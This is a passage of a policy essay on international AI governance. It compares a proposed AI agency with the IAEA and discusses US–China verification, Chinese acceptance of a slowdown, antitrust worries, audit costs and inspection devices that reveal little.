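Supporters of an AI agency often cite the IAEA because both technologies have civilian uses and depend on inputs that few countries can make.

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount that matters | The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb | Falls as training methods improve |
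| Physical traces | Radiation and particles that can remain for years | Heat and electricity use during the work, few reliable traces afterwards |
| Copying the product | Each weapon needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model |
| Main sites | Reactors and enrichment plants, many under state control | Mostly private data centres that also do ordinary work |
| Inspection among rivals | Decades of practice | None for training runs |

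The comparison is strongest for chips and weakest for trained models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector who arrives after training may find every chip in place while copies of the model are already in other countries. Limits on chips would therefore have to take effect before or during training.

The IAEA also mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the two leading developers, the United States and China. Their position is closer to that of the United States and Russia under the New START treaty, which allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Those visits stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026, so even a working inspection system depends on political relations.

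Iraq showed the danger of checking only what a government declares. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was in the same complex as sites they inspected. The agency later obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept them. An AI agency that visited only registered data centres could miss secret AI development in the same way.

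The IAEA can't punish a violator. It refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement could embarrass either country, but enforcement would depend on what the other country was willing to do.

### Whether China could accept a slowdown

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, ABC News reported. Beijing had a specific reason to object, because Amodei wants to keep the chip controls and wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

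Singer, who supports pacing, thinks Beijing's refusal reflects the present rivalry and may soften as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Salib, another supporter, recommends that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage China to accept a pacing deal that binds both countries. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also confirm the suspicion that safety is a cover for containment.

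Which country benefits from a limit depends on the kind of limit. Requiring both countries to improve their models at no more than the same rate would keep the leader ahead, while a fixed cap on training size would let the follower catch up to the cap. China would therefore have more reason to accept a cap, and the United States more reason to refuse it. A ban on help with biological weapons avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who is ahead, which is a good reason for Amodei to put it first.

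The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to starting with a closed group of friendly states, an approach Amodei had also taken in an earlier essay. It argues that such a group would struggle with verification and legitimacy, since a pathogen would not stop at its borders. Amodei could reply that democracies host most frontier developers and that his steps don't have to happen in strict order. This reply would answer the objection about effectiveness better than the one about legitimacy.

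### Whether the rules favour large companies

Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, accused Anthropic of acting like "a market leader that wants to freeze the market", according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. He was responding to Amodei's earlier call for mandatory audits, but the charge applies at least as well to a slowdown. If leading companies agree on how fast to improve their products, customers may get less competition. Leicht notes that antitrust law could prevent such an agreement.

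The best protection is to have a public authority set the limits and to exempt small developers. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run in the example would cost about $43 million, and a $2 million audit would add about 5 percent. A laboratory that trains small models would have no audit to pay for.

But the exemption would become harder to maintain as algorithms improved. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, after 16 months a company could match the example's model with a quarter of the operations, which would fall below the European threshold. The training run would cost about $11 million, and the same audit would add almost 19 percent to that cost. Regulators would have to choose between lowering the threshold, which would burden smaller companies,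 and letting equally capable models go uninspected. They could combine the computing threshold with capability tests, but would then need access to more models.

Open-weight models are another problem, because nobody can recall them once they are published and retraining one may take only a few chips. Governments could require tests before publication, the last point at which a rule can apply to every copy. Monitoring data centres would still help against large-scale misuse, since a criminal can run a few agents at home but would need far more hardware to run thousands.

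### Inspection without espionage

An inspector who can confirm that a company obeys a limit may also learn where its data centres are, how it trains its models and how to steal those models. A complete map of a country's data centres and power connections would also help a saboteur. Baker and colleagues also want safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power, because a chip that can send a government records of its computations could help that government control what people compute.

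Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem in confirming that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the bomb's design. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed equipment that took a detailed measurement but showed only a green or red light. Governments never used it to verify a treaty. A similar device for AI might sit in a sealed box, examine network traffic, and report only whether a training run had exceeded the agreed size.

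Each side would then distrust the device used to check compliance. Beijing already fears hidden access in American chips, so it is unlikely to accept a system that relies on keys held by Nvidia. A device separate from the chips seems more promising, especially if both countries build it from parts they can examine. They could make several identical devices, let the host choose some at random to take apart, and install the rest. This would give the host some confidence that the devices contained no transmitter, and the inspector could seal the installed ones against tampering. The procedure would not reveal undeclared data centres.
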